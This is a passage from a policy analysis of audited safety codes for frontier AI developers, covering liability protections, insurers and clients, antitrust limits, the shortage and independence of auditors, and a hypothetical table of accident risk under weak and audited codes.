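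The defence in SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer, but it would also have made a lenient certificate very valuable. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors. A registry like the one in AB 1405 might discourage the worst auditors, but registration alone does not prove that an auditor found the problems that existed.

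Some developers want a national law. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The proposal could serve both safety and Anthropic's dominance, because compulsory testing would stop rivals from undercutting Anthropic on safety and would be easier for Anthropic to afford than for a small newcomer.

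#### Clients and insurers

Large clients could affect AI developers as they did security companies, but the demand is easier to see among businesses that build products on frontier models. AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, a company that develops standards for insuring AI, now offer a joint assessment of AI agents. Desai reports that it combines an established type of security examination with technical tests that auditors repeat every quarter. A business could pass without anyone auditing the developer of the underlying model.

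Some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and others sell special cover for it. If insurers charged businesses less for using audited models, those businesses would have a reason to press developers for audits. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits everyday failures in the use of AI better than the largely unknown risks of developing frontier models. An insurer can estimate how often an AI customer service agent gives bad advice, but it has no history of AI catastrophes to base a price on.

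Governments could also refuse to buy from unaudited developers, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, especially for health and defence. But audit requirements from clients would put little pressure on developers such as Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise selling to businesses or releasing products.

### Competition law and the supply of auditors

Competing developers must consider American antitrust law when they enforce a shared code. The law does not automatically forbid them to agree on a safety standard or expel a member that fails to meet it. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a retailer was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that businesses needed to compete.

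This ruling would offer little protection to a code that covered all the leading AI developers. Together they would have a great deal of market power, and if large clients insisted on the code's certificate, an expelled developer could argue that its rivals had shut it out of the market. An agreement to delay new models would be even riskier, because it would directly restrict what the companies sell. The code would be easier to defend if an independent body set the standard and decided on expulsions, and if each company chose its own release dates.

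Auditors could also carry commercial secrets between clients. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but make it harder to find enough auditors and to compare developers.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Three people investigated the Hugging Face incident, and they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

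Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, or 24 person-months. The same assessment at all six Accord signatories would take 144 person-months, or 12 people working for a year. That is manageable, but the assessment covers only one part of a full audit. Auditors also need rare skills, and many people who have them own shares in the companies they would be checking.

An auditor with so few clients would find it difficult to be financially independent. In other fields, auditor independence rules often treat a client as a concern if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor paid equally by the six signatories, and by no one else, would get almost 17% of its fees from each. It would need clients outside frontier AI, or money from a common fund, to stay below either limit.

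A code that required audits before there were enough auditors could lose members who were willing to comply, or push them towards unqualified firms. A small auditor might also refuse to examine the most dangerous systems if a single lawsuit could bankrupt it. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who work in good faith, and extra training for university researchers who already have many of the technical skills. Developers would need a realistic timetable too. IATA gave its airlines up to three years, even though auditing an airline was a far more familiar task than auditing an AI developer.

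### Six developers and two possible codes

Whether it is worth losing members depends on how much the audits reduce risk and on what the other developers do. If six developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a grave accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident that year is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4%.

In this hypothetical example, all six developers would sign a weak code that cut each one's risk from 2% to 1.8%. Only four would join an audited code, but it would cut their risk to 1%. The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions.

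| Case | Risk for each member | Risk for each outsider | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | – | 2% | 11.4% |
| Weak code, six members | 1.8% | – | 10.3% |
| Audited code, four members | 1% | 2% | 7.7% |
| Audited code, and the outsiders take more risk | 1% | 4% | 11.5% |
| Audited code with lenient auditors | 1.8% | 2% | 10.7% |
| Weak code for all six, with audits for four | 1% for four, 1.8% for two | – | 7.4% |

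If the outsiders don't change their behaviour, the audited code is clearly better despite losing a third of the developers. Even with only two members, it would be better than the weak code, because the overall risk would be 9.6%.

But while the members wait for their auditors, the two outsiders could rush out new models to win customers, and investors might reward them for it. If this doubled each outsider's risk to 4%, the total would be 11.5%, slightly worse than having no code. The audited code beats the weak one only while each outsider's risk stays below about 3.4%.

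There is no evidence that outsiders would take twice as much risk, and they could become more careful if clients asked why they had no audit. It is also doubtful that the accidents would be independent, since developers use similar methods and could share a blind spot. The calculation mainly shows that a sponsor should watch the companies that refuse an audit as closely as those that accept it.

Lenient auditing would also undermine the result. If audits reduced the four members' risk only to 1.8%, the audited code would do worse than the weak code signed by all six developers.

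Keeping all six in the weak code and auditing the four that are willing gives the lowest risk in the table, 7.4%. ICoCA's affiliate class works on a similar principle. The two unaudited developers would still need some outside monitoring, because otherwise the code's administrators couldn't tell whether their risk was 1.8% or 4%.
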